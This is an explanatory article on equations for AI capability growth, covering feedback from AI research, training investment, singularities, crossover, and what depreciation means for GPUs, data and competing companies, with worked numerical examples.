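# Growth models of AI capability with training investment, depreciation and saturation

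## What a capability growth model contains

A capability growth model is an equation, or a small set of them, for how fast artificial intelligence improves. It treats AI capability as a quantity that accumulates, much as economists treat a country's machines and buildings. Spending on new AI systems and research done by AI add to this quantity, and obsolescence reduces it. Forecasters use these models mainly to ask whether progress will fade, continue at a steady pace or speed up once AI does a large part of the work of building its successors. The same equation can produce any of these outcomes, depending on a few numbers in it.

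### Stocks, flows and rates

Suppose a town library holds 10,000 books. It buys 600 a year and loses 400 a year to wear and theft. The 10,000 is a stock, a quantity measured at one moment. The 600 and the 400 are flows, quantities per unit of time. A stock changes only through its flows, so this one grows by 200 books a year.

Dividing that yearly change by the stock gives the growth rate, here 200/10,000, or 2% a year. At a steady 2% a year, the stock doubles in about 35 years. For continuous growth, this doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, so a growth rate twice as high halves the time.

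A law of motion is an equation that gives a stock's rate of change from its current level and its inputs. If the library adds 600 books and loses 4% of its books each year, its law of motion is dB/dt = 600 − 0.04B, where B is the number of books and dB/dt is the change in B per year. The 4% is the depreciation rate, which economists write as δ.

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If a library buys 0.5% more books when its budget rises by 1%, the elasticity of purchases to budget is 0.5. Percentages have no units, so elasticities can be compared across things as different as chips and ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses elasticities to describe every link in AI development, including how much a 1% gain in the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's capability. When an output is proportional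 to a fixed power of an input, the elasticity is that power. For example, an output proportional to the square root of its input has an elasticity of 0.5, and doubling the input multiplies the output by about 1.41.

### The general equation

Write A for the capability stock. In its general form the law of motion is:

dA/dt = (gains from investment) + (gains from AI's own research) − (losses)

The first term is training investment, which covers the compute, data and labour that go into better models each year. The second term, AI research, depends on A because a more capable system does more useful research. This dependence makes the equation a feedback loop. Losses are usually a fixed fraction of the stock, δA. If the stock is 100 and investment adds 10 a year, AI research adds 6 and losses remove 4, capability is growing at 12% a year. Next year's figure will differ because at least two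 of the three terms, AI research and losses, change with the stock.

A ceiling also slows growth. One common way to model it is to multiply the gains by 1 − A/K, where K is the highest level A can reach. This factor is close to one while A is small relative to K and falls to zero when A reaches K.

Individual models include only some of these terms. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, propose a law of motion for a single AI company in which compute and data add to the stock of "general cognitive capability" and depreciation reduces it. This form, gains minus upkeep, is older than its use for AI. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviews an equation for the growth of cities in which a city divides its resources between maintaining what it has and building more.

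*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) has no depreciation, and it multiplies its terms where the general form adds them. Its pace of progress is a baseline rate of research, times a factor for the help AI gives, times a factor that shrinks as further improvements get harder to find. When the terms add, a given investment raises the stock by the same amount however good the AI is at research. When they multiply, doubling the baseline doubles the pace at every level of capability, and AI help increases the pace by a larger absolute amount in a laboratory that was already moving fast.

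### Kinds of growth

The simplest family of feedback equations is dA/dt = kA^p, where k is a constant and p, the feedback exponent, is the elasticity of yearly improvement with respect to the current level, A. The table shows five members of the family. All start at 100 and initially grow by 20 points a year.

| Year | Decelerating (p = −1) | Linear (p = 0) | Quadratic (p = ½) | Exponential (p = 1) | Accelerating (p = 2) |
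|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 118 | 120 | 121 | 122 | 125 |
| 2 | 134 | 140 | 144 | 149 | 167 |
| 3 | 148 | 160 | 169 | 182 | 250 |
| 4 | 161 | 180 | 196 | 223 | 500 |

Growth is linear when each year brings the same gain, and decelerating when each year's gain is smaller than the last. It is exponential when the growth rate is constant, here about 22% a year. It is accelerating, meaning faster than exponential, when the growth rate rises. In the last column, the rate rises from 25% in the first year to 100% in the fourth.

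In the quadratic column, yearly gains increase (21 points, then 23, 25 and 27) while the growth rate falls from 21% to 16%. "Speeding up" can mean either larger gains or a higher growth rate, and growth between linear and exponential speeds up only in the first sense. The opposite term, "fizzling out", has the same ambiguity. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to all growth below exponential, which is strange when the yearly gains are increasing.

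The cases differ more clearly in their doubling times. The exponential column always doubles every three and a half years. The linear column takes five years to double the first time and ten the second, while the accelerating column takes two and a half years and then one and a quarter. Each doubling in the accelerating column takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into five years. The equation therefore has no finite value at year 5, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

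Accelerating growth does not always make capability infinite in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continues, the growth rate rises forever, but the capability is still finite at every date.

The growth rate of AI capability can rise just because people invest more money and chips. Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration only for a rise that needs no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. Much of the debate about AI that improves AI is about whether the feedback is strong enough to meet that condition.

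### What the capability stock measures

Models differ in what A stands for. In many recent ones it is algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By their figures, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of roughly two and a half a year, doubling about every nine months.

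Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) calculate its growth from three yearly factors in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. Each year, compute per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to tenfold a year.

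Both of these measure what goes into a system or how efficiently it reaches a given capability, while other measures track what the system can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. The time horizon, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task a model can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a person. Burtsev uses the falling cost of a fixed set of tasks on a logarithmic scale, where a constant percentage improvement appears as a straight line. On some other scale, the same progress would be a curve.

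The choice of what A measures determines what a result describes. Ord remarks that a model in which A is efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion", where the same chips yield ever more AI labour, but leaves open how intelligent that labour becomes. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while capability did not, for instance if models were near a hard ceiling. They also distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that the rest of the economy pays for. A single variable A cannot represent one set of skills improving faster than the other.

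### From Good to the current models

Good (1966) described the idea before it was put into equations. He argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues dispute that this is certain. Machines may well design better machines, but the gains may still shrink if ideas get harder to find or some other input limits the research.

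*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) expresses the feedback in two equations. In the first, money spent on AI times the computing power a dollar buys adds to the community of computer scientists, human and artificial. In the second, computing power per dollar improves at a rate proportional to the size of that community. The human community alone doubles computing power per dollar every four years.

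Solomonoff then tried three levels of spending. At the highest, a year's spending at the starting price would buy AI equal to the entire human community, and the community's size reaches infinity in a little under 5 years. With a tenth of the money this takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, between 21 and 22. Cutting investment a hundredfold thus lengthens the wait less than fivefold, because feedback drives most of the growth once it starts. The equations include neither depreciation nor any increase in the difficulty of progress. Solomonoff warns that such results usually mean that the equations stop being valid as the infinity approaches.

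The model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) has only two variables, world knowledge and computer speed. If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as it had for decades. If computers produce the knowledge instead, the same relation between knowledge and speed leads to a singularity.

Economists reached similar equations by studying the history of whole economies. Sandberg and Ord both refer back to a 1993 model by Michael Kremer, in which more people produce more technology and better technology supports more people, so growth speeds up as population rises. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified research equation in which long-run growth depends on outside factors such as population growth. Many models of the time implied that a larger research effort would make growth permanently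 faster, but the record of the industrialised countries did not support this. Several recent models of AI research start from Jones's equation.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, brought AI and the possibility of singularities into this tradition. They cautioned that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework, which Cunningham and colleagues count among the first formal models of an AI takeoff, applied the economists' tools to AI development itself. The literature has grown quickly since. One reason, according to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, is that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones.

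### Uses and limits of the equations

As Ord notes, differential equations, which relate a quantity's rate of change to its present level, are the standard tool for feedback loops in physics, engineering and economics. They suit AI research because the size of the next improvement depends on how good the present systems are. Sandberg's more modest and probably sounder case is that they force modellers to state their assumptions, and that the forecasts may be less useful than comparing what happens when an assumption changes.

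The form of the equation is one of those assumptions, and it can determine the result. If dA/dt = kA^p, A reaches infinity in finite time for every p above 1, whatever the facts about AI. A result that follows from the choice of equation is therefore not evidence for or against explosive growth. Sandberg observes that growth economists have tended to choose equations that rule out explosive growth because they find it unrealistic, and suspects that people who expect a singularity have the opposite bias when they fit curves to history.

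But an infinity in the equation is a poor reason to reject the model. Newton's theory of gravity also has singularities, and Sandberg treats singularities as signs of where a theory stops applying. Ord similarly argues that accelerating growth could describe AI well across many orders of magnitude before some limit takes effect, just as an exponential describes the early part of an S-shaped curve.

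Two limits are harder to overcome. First, a rising capability curve is not enough to determine what is causing the rise. Burtsev shows that a large enough human research effort can produce fast progress even when feedback is weak, and that strong feedback can at first be too slow to notice. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the feedback itself. Second, the models predict dates poorly. Burtsev places human-level AI halfway to the ceiling purely for illustration, and calls the scenarios conditional demonstrations, not forecasts.

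Small disagreements about growth rates compound, even when the form of growth is agreed. Genewein and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of six times. Under exponential growth, the two projections differ by a factor of 2 after one year and 32 after five. In an accelerating model the gap widens faster, because an early lead also raises the later growth rate.

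## Investment, feedback and depreciation in the simplest model

The simplest version of the general equation that still has all three terms is

dA/dt = I + sA − δA

Here I is training investment, δ is the depreciation rate and s is the yearly gain that each unit of existing capability contributes through AI's own research. If s is 0.1, a stock of 50 adds 5 units a year to itself. The equation is linear because A appears only to the first power. Even so, growth can be linear, exponential or neither, depending on how s compares with δ.

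All three terms must be in units of capability per year, including I, even though companies report investment in dollars and chips. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of AI sovereignty, proposes a similar balance for the expertise an institution retains. Its equation multiplies incoming opportunities by the fraction the institution converts into lasting capability, then subtracts losses. The review adds that such a balance does not justify adding together money, researcher counts and computing hours.

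AI spending may convert poorly into capability. Genewein and colleagues consider the possibility that effective compute has to grow exponentially to keep capability growing linearly. A company in that position could multiply its compute every year while the investment term I stayed constant.

### Investment and losses

If I = 20 a year, the starting stock is 50, and s and δ are both zero, the stock is 70 after one year and 250 after ten. Growth is linear, and the growth rate falls from 40% a year at the start to 8% after ten years because the same 20 units are a smaller share of the growing stock.

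Now let the stock lose 20% a year, so δ = 0.2. At 50, losses are 10 a year and the stock grows by the remaining 10. At 80, losses are 16 and it grows by 4. At 100, losses equal investment and growth stops. Economists call this level the steady state, and setting dA/dt to zero gives its value, I/δ.

If the stock depreciates by a fifth each year, a unit of capability lasts five years on average, so the steady state equals five years of investment. Doubling investment from 20 to 40 a year doubles the steady state from 100 to 200, but the gap between the stock and its steady state still halves every three and a half years. A stock that starts above the steady state falls towards it.

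Upkeep grows with the stock while investment stays constant, so the whole budget eventually goes into replacing what is lost. Growth can therefore slow in this way even if research is as productive as before. Zhang and Zhang's law of motion for an AI company has this form, except that its δ can change over time.

### Adding the AI's own research

The terms sA and δA are both proportional to the stock, so only the difference between s and δ matters:

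dA/dt = I + (s − δ)A

Ord makes the same subtraction for animals, whose population grows at the birth rate minus the death rate.

When s is below δ, feedback offsets only part of the losses. The stock still settles, but at the higher level I/(δ − s). With s = 0.1 this is 200, twice the level without feedback. The level doubles because each unit of capability lasts five years on average and adds 0.1 units a year, producing half a unit over its life. That half produces a quarter, the quarter produces an eighth, and so on, so each unit added by investment leads to two units in total, including itself.

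The ratio s/δ is therefore the number of new units that each unit produces before it is lost, and each unit of investment leads to 1/(1 − s/δ) units in total. The same formula applies to a nuclear reactor that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. A steady outside source of neutrons gives a steady neutron population, which is larger the closer the reactor is to sustaining itself. Burtsev finds an equation of this type for small deviations from a trend in AI progress, with s/δ replaced by the strength of feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder.

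When s equals δ, AI research adds as many units as depreciation removes, so the stock grows by I each year, as it would with investment alone. In the example, both amounts reach 50 units a year by year ten.

When s is above δ, growth becomes exponential. The solution takes one step. Define B as A + I/(s − δ). Then dB/dt = (s − δ)B, so B grows exponentially at the rate s − δ, and subtracting the constant again gives

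A(t) = (A₀ + I/(s − δ)) × e^((s − δ)t) − I/(s − δ)

where A₀ is the starting stock. The formula also holds for s below δ, where the exponential part shrinks over time and leaves the steady state. The table applies it to the example, with I = 20, δ = 0.2 and a starting stock of 50.

| Year | s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 59 | 64 | 70 | 76 |
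| 5 | 82 | 109 | 150 | 212 |
| 10 | 93 | 145 | 250 | 480 |
| 20 | 99 | 180 | 450 | 1,647 |
| 50 | 100 | 199 | 1,050 | 36,903 |

After one year the largest stock is less than a third larger than the smallest, but after fifty years it is about 370 times as large. From only the first year or two of data, it would be hard to tell a process that is about to stall from one that will grow exponentially, especially if the measure of capability were noisy.

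The growth rate, I/A + s − δ, falls even in the last column, from 50% a year at the start to about 14% after ten years, and it approaches 10%. Cunningham and colleagues show that, with investment fixed, the growth rate can rise only if the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A is above one. In the last column this elasticity rises from 0.2 to 0.7 over ten years and approaches one without exceeding it. The linear model cannot produce self-sustaining acceleration for any values of s and δ.

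Cunningham and colleagues also call exponential growth a knife-edge, because it needs an elasticity of exactly one. It looks common in the linear model, where every s above δ leads to it, because writing the feedback as sA fixes the feedback exponent p at 1 and leaves only the strength of the feedback to vary.

When s exceeds δ, investment affects the level of capability but not its eventual growth rate. Without investment, the stock in the last column would be 136 after ten years instead of 480. In the long run it would be a fifth of the size, equivalent to a delay of about 16 years at 10% growth. Ord notes that adding a small constant to a feedback equation usually doesn't change the kind of growth, and I is such a constant. The exception is s = δ, where investment is the only source of growth.

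### When gains and losses nearly cancel

Because the long-run outcome depends on s − δ, an error in either number matters most when the two are close. With δ = 0.2 and I = 20, raising s from 0.10 to 0.11 increases the steady state from 200 to 222. Raising s from 0.18 to 0.19 increases the steady state from 1,000 to 2,000, and at s = 0.20 there is no steady state.

| s | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Long run |
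|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 236 | 817 | 1,283 | Settles at 2,000 |
| 0.20 | 250 | 1,050 | 2,050 | Grows by 20 a year |
| 0.21 | 266 | 1,380 | 3,572 | Growth rate approaches 1% a year |

The ten-year figures differ by only about 6% from one row to the next. The same error away from s = δ has a similar effect, since raising s from 0.30 to 0.31 changes the ten-year stock by about 7%. The sensitivity near s = δ therefore matters much less for a ten-year forecast than for predicting whether growth will eventually stop. It also takes a long time to show up in data. At s = 0.19, the stock needs 69 years to close half the gap to its steady state.

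Measuring s and δ separately makes their difference even more uncertain. Suppose the best estimates are 0.21 and 0.20, each accurate to within 10%. The difference could then be anywhere from −0.031 to 0.051, so even its sign is unknown. At the lower end the stock settles at about 650, and at the upper end it eventually doubles every 14 years. Measuring the net rate directly, from how fast the stock changes at different levels with investment held constant, would avoid the subtraction.

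### Growing and stopping investment

Investment in AI has not been constant. Suppose that I grows exponentially at the rate g and that there is no feedback, so s = 0. The stock ends up growing at the same rate as investment. If it grows at g, its yearly gain is gA, and the law of motion becomes gA = I − δA. Solving for A gives

A = I/(g + δ)

Depreciation lowers the level of the stock but not its long-run growth rate. With g = 0.2, δ = 0.2 and I = 20 at the start, the formula gives a stock of 50, so the example is on this path from the beginning. After ten years, investment has reached 148 and the stock 369. Without depreciation, the stock would have reached 689 and would eventually be about twice as large as with depreciation.

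The sum g + δ has a counterpart in the Solow model, the standard economic model of how a country accumulates capital. If the workforce grows at rate n, capital per worker falls both because machines wear out and because there are more workers to equip. Holding capital per worker at k therefore takes investment per worker of (δ + n)k, as the textbook figure *Population Growth in the Solow Model* explains. For AI, the corresponding ratio is capability per unit of yearly investment, which depreciation and investment growth both reduce.

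Depreciation is hard to detect when investment grows quickly. Genewein and colleagues project that hardware spending will rise by a factor of 2.5 a year, a continuous rate of about 0.92. If additions to capability grew that fast, a δ of 0.2 would lower the stock by only 18% compared with no depreciation, because most of the stock would be less than a year old. When investment is constant, the same δ puts a limit on the stock. Data from years of rapid spending growth are therefore little help in predicting what would happen if spending levelled off.

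The stock keeps growing for a while after investment levels off. In the example with g = 0.2, suppose investment stays at 148 from year ten onward. The stock is then 369 and its new steady state is 148/0.2, or 739, so it can still double. In general, it can grow by a further factor of 1 + g/δ, but the gains shrink every year.

Stopping investment entirely has a different effect, which depends on s. The equation reduces to dA/dt = (s − δ)A. If investment in the earlier example, with I = 20 throughout, stops at the end of year ten, the four stocks five years later are as follows:

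| | s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 93 | 145 | 250 | 480 |
| Year 15, investment continues | 98 | 167 | 350 | 920 |
| Year 15, investment stops | 34 | 88 | 250 | 791 |

Without feedback, the capability stock falls by almost two-thirds, whereas with s = 0.3 it keeps growing and is only 14% smaller than it would have been. A trained model's weights do not wear out, so the practical meaning of such a decline depends on what δ represents.

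A halt in investment would also show whether growth came from rising investment or from feedback, which a growth curve alone cannot. With δ = 0.2, a stock with no feedback and investment growing at 20% a year eventually grows at 20% a year, and so does a stock with constant investment and s = 0.4. If investment stopped, the first stock would shrink by about a fifth a year and the second would keep growing at 20%. When investment grows at rate g and there is also feedback, the long-run growth rate is the larger of g and s − δ. Feedback that is strong enough to sustain growth by itself therefore has no effect on the long-run rate if s − δ is less than g.

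### The models on the SL4 mailing list

People on SL4, a mailing list about the technological singularity, were adding outside effort to self-improvement in this way well before the recent economics papers. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement, meaning a simulation in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out simulations where the agents receive outside information on how to improve, which leaves only the sA term of the linear model.

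Eight months later, Hines posted six models to the list in *simplistic models of capability growth* (2009), hoping that people who disagreed would reply with equations. In the simplest, capability grows at a rate proportional to an engineer's effort. In another, the rate is proportional to capability itself, and in a third it is inversely proportional to capability, so each improvement takes longer than the last. The fourth model adds growth from effort to growth from self-improvement. It is the linear model with δ = 0, I equal to effort times its productivity, and s equal to "capability growth per capability". Hines describes it as an engineer and her system working side by side until the system's improvements to itself outweigh hers.

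The feedback term sA overtakes investment I when the stock A reaches I/s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a point "crossover" in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, defines crossover as the point beyond which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. The summary suggests that a feedback loop of recursive self-improvement begins after crossover.

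Once the model includes depreciation, capability can pass crossover and still level off. With I = 20, δ = 0.2 and s = 0.15, a stock that starts at 50 passes crossover at 133 after about five and a half years, then settles at 400. At that level the AI contributes 60 units a year and people contribute 20, so AI does three-quarters of the work, but depreciation cancels the full 80 units. The AI's share of all gains in the steady state is s/δ. A laboratory could therefore report that AI does most of its research even though feedback is well below the level that exponential growth requires.

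Crossover still helps predict the future of two projects that are improving equally fast today. The reading-group summary includes a simulation of two projects that start at the same size and pace. One supplies all its own inputs, while the other is improved mostly by the rest of the world. The self-reliant project takes off far sooner. The linear model gives a similar contrast. A stock of 50 that gains 25 a year at first, all from its own net growth, reaches about 7,400 after ten years. The stock in the example with s = 0.3 also gains 25 a year at first, but 20 of that comes from investment, and it reaches only 480 in the same time.

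In Hines's fifth model, self-improvement occurs only above a threshold level of capability. Hines thought that most rhetoric about artificial general intelligence assumed this version. Without depreciation, any amount of effort eventually reaches the threshold, but with depreciation the stock can level off below it. Suppose that s is zero below a stock of 120 and 0.3 above it, with δ = 0.2. Investment of 20 a year brings the stock to 100, where it stays. Investment of 25 a year would bring it to 125, so it passes the threshold after about 13 and a half years and then grows exponentially, even if all investment stops. Investment can therefore determine whether growth is exponential, which it never does in the plain linear model.

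### What a linear model leaves out

The linear model holds s constant, so the ten-thousandth unit of capability contributes as much to research as the tenth. But s would fall as the stock grows if ideas get harder to find, and rise if better systems are disproportionately good at research. Either case requires a feedback term that is not proportional to A. The equation also has no ceiling on capability, and in it improvements feed back instantly. If the stock changed only once a year, with each year's gains based on its level at the start of that year, the example with s = 0.3 would reach 448 after ten years instead of 480.

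I and sA are also harder to separate in practice than in the equation. If a company reinvests a fixed share of its revenue, and revenue is proportional to capability, that investment is proportional to A and belongs in the sA term. Counting it in I would understate the feedback.

Adding I and sA also treats the contributions of people and AI as interchangeable, so that enough of one can always replace the other. Hines's sixth model drops this assumption. It divides a system into a part that the system can modify and a fixed part, and every cycle of work has to pass through both. If each part has a speed of 100, the whole runs at 50. Making the modifiable part nine times faster raises the whole to 90, and no further improvement to that part can bring the whole past 100.

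Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies a similar idea to AI research. He argues against the assumption that quantity can always replace quality, which would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many complementary tasks, and AI can do only some of them. The remaining tasks limit total output, however much AI labour is available. With his preferred value for how easily tasks substitute for one another, unlimited AI labour that can do half of the tasks raises research output to about six times what human researchers produce alone. If AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

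In this model, human and AI labour simply add up whenever the share of tasks AI can do is at least as large as its share of total labour, because people can then concentrate on the tasks AI cannot do. The share of tasks AI must be able to do rises from half when it supplies half the labour to 99% when it supplies 99%. The linear model therefore better describes a laboratory where AI is versatile but scarce than one where AI is abundant but still cannot do some essential part of the work.

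## What depreciation means for an AI system

The weights of a trained AI model are a file of numbers, and a copy that sits unused for ten years will work as well as it does today. A depreciation rate for AI therefore has to describe some loss other than wear. It could describe any of four losses, which belong in different equations.

| Loss | What declines | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips fail or leave service | Computing capacity | Compute equation |
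| Data and knowledge go stale | Performance on current tasks | Capability equation, if the measure changes with the world |
| Rivals improve | Prices and market share | Revenue equation |
| A new model starts training from scratch | The usefulness of past training runs | Compute equation |

### Chips that fail or leave service

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which seldom wear out. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyses 855 days of error logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Errors often crashed users' jobs, but double-bit memory errors, which the chip cannot correct, affected only six of the 848 A40 and A100 GPUs, mostly during initial testing. The GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time. The 0.5% downtime is not depreciation, because it lowers capacity by a fixed amount and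 does not build up from year to year.

In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) puts physical replacements on Delta at 0.36% a year for the A100 and 0.82% for the newer H100. The often quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, when 16,384 H100s had 220 GPU and memory faults in 54 days. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions to the training run, and that most memory faults need only a restart.

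Companies usually retire GPUs that still work. Google Cloud closed its last P100 servers in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's Azure dropped the V100 eight years after its launch. Until it is retired, a GPU computes about as fast as when it was new, so the compute stock shrinks mainly through retirements.

A constant depreciation rate overstates retirements when the fleet is growing. Suppose every GPU serves six years and purchases grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues project for hardware spending. The GPUs that retire this year were bought when purchases were 1/244 of today's, and they make up about 0.4% of the fleet. A constant rate of one-sixth would remove 17%, and the GATE model of AI and the economy uses about 30% in its compute equation. Actual retirements would reach 17% a year only after purchases had been flat for six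 years.

Owners can stop using GPUs for the most demanding work well before they retire them. Epoch AI defines a chip's "frontier lifespan" as the time from its release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) notes that owners can move older chips to lighter tasks. An equation for the compute that trains frontier models therefore needs a higher loss rate than one for all AI compute.

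### Rents and accounting lifetimes

A GPU's rental price falls faster than its performance. Amazon's cloud rented out the A100 for $4.10 an hour in 2020. By Zeoli's figures, it now rents for between $1.02 and $1.58, a decline of about 18% a year. Running an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour, so it is still worth keeping in service.

The decline is not steady, and a fixed depreciation rate cannot account for periods when value rises. Spot rents for the H100 fell from $4.77 an hour in mid-2024 to $3.60 in early 2025. One-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. In October 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that even an H100 was worth more than a year earlier because compute was still scarce, as Feeley (2026) reports in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*.

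Companies must choose a useful life over which to spread the cost of their servers. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists six years for CoreWeave and generally for Alphabet, five to five and a half for Meta, and two to six for Microsoft. On 1 January 2025, Amazon and Meta changed their estimates in opposite directions. Amazon cut the life of some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development in the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in its 2025 annual report. The change reduced its profit for the year by $1.0 billion. Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which contributed $2.6 billion of its $60.5 billion in earnings, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*.

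Critics think even five years is too long. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a Princeton CITP post, puts the useful life at one to three years. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports the investor Michael Burry's estimate that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive. Zeoli instead criticises the timing of depreciation. An H100 bought in 2023 earns about half of its six-year cash in the first two years, but companies charge the same depreciation every year, so profits look best while the fleet is young and growing.

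AI hardware can be a good investment even if its useful life is short. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a fully used AI data centre pays for itself in about a year at October 2025 rental prices. A long life doesn't guarantee a good return, however, because a chip can still run while, as Rajgopal argues, the cost of buying the same computing capability elsewhere collapses.

Evidence from retirements and failures favours using the longer lifetimes in the compute equation. One to three years is easier to defend as the period in which a chip earns most of its money. Shortening an accounting schedule from six years to five changes reported profit but not the number of working GPUs.

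### Data and knowledge that go stale

A model trained on data up to 2024 contains nothing about 2026, and people's questions change. In *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025) treat this as a separate loss from the one caused by better algorithms. Whether it belongs in the capability equation depends on how A is measured. An old model gets the same score every year on a fixed benchmark, so δ is zero, but its score falls on a test that always uses the latest software libraries, so δ is positive. Measures of algorithmic efficiency do not capture this loss because they use fixed tasks.

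Farach and colleagues also count the damage from retraining models on AI-generated text as depreciation. But this damage affects the next model and leaves the existing weights unchanged. It makes training investment less productive, so it reduces the gains in the equation rather than raising δ.

Zhang and Zhang give data its own stock:

dD/dt = ηQ − μD

Here Q is how much customers use the model, η is the rate at which usage turns into good training data, and μ is the rate at which data lose relevance. With constant usage, the stock of data settles at ηQ/μ. If μ is 0.5 per year, the stock levels off at two years' worth of new data, however long the company keeps collecting. As data go stale, later models improve more slowly, but the present model does not get worse.

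The ratio η/μ also affects competition in the simulations. A company's early lead in data fades if the ratio is below about 1.5, but above that the lead grows until one company has the whole market. When data age quickly, a leader gains less from its past customers.

The loss of human know-how is the most plausible example of a true loss of capability. A laboratory loses expertise when researchers leave, and code tuned for one chip may be useless on the next. If A includes such knowledge, δ should be above zero, though probably small for methods the laboratory has written down.

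### Value lost to better models

Depreciation is central to Zhang and Zhang's theory of competition between AI companies. With their capability stock written as A, the law of motion for company i is

dAᵢ/dt = F(Cᵢ, Dᵢ) − δᵢAᵢ

where C is compute and D is data. The gains are

F = B[αC^ρ + (1 − α)D^ρ]^(γ/ρ)

where B is the company's productivity. They set α = 0.35, ρ = −0.2 and γ = 1.3. A negative ρ means that compute and data are poor substitutes, and a γ above one means that doubling both more than doubles the gains. If C and D both start at 1, doubling both multiplies the yearly gain by about 2.5, while doubling compute alone raises it by 35%. Even unlimited compute would raise it only about 16-fold if data stayed fixed.

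The depreciation rate has three parts:

δᵢ = δ₀ + δ₁g + δ₂ × max(0, gapᵢ)

The depreciation rate has three parts. The first, the constant δ₀, covers physical wear and the upkeep of code. The second is proportional to g, the growth rate of the technological frontier. The third applies only to companies behind the leader, and equals δ₂ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's capability to the company's own. With δ₂ at 0.6, a company half as capable as the leader loses a further 42% a year.

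Sensitivity to the frontier comes from customers' willingness to switch:

δ₁ = 1 + θ(1 − 1/N)

N is the number of companies and θ measures how strongly demand responds to capability. With θ = 2.5 and four equal companies, a 1% gain in capability raises a company's market share by about 1.9%, which makes δ₁ about 2.9. If the frontier grows by 10% a year, a company that does not improve its capability loses nearly 30% of its value a year. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

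The paper is a theoretical preprint, and the 30% figure comes from assumed parameters, not measurement. The figure leaves out δ₀, which the paper sets at 8%, and the full formula gives about 37%. The paper's simulation uses 1.5 for δ₁, which gives 23%. In that simulation, a leader that stops investing falls from a quarter of the market to almost nothing in three years, whereas a loss of 23% a year would leave it with about an eighth.

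The assumed 10% growth of the frontier matters even more. If the frontier instead grew threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume for algorithmic efficiency, the same formula would cut a static company's value by a factor of more than 20 each year. The formula is an approximation for companies growing in step with the frontier, so it is unreliable for a company that falls behind this quickly.

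A bigger problem is that the law of motion subtracts δᵢAᵢ from the capability stock, although Zhang and Zhang derive δᵢ from the falling value of a unit of capability. Their proof holds capability itself constant, apart from δ₀. Taken literally, the equation implies that a rival's new release would make a company's own model worse at reasoning.

The loss makes more sense in the revenue equation. Suppose a company has a capability stock of 100 and uses its revenue to add 20 units a year. If better rivals cut that revenue by a quarter and investment falls in proportion, the company adds 15 units the next year, so its capability still rises. Subtracting 29% from the stock instead would make its capability fall.

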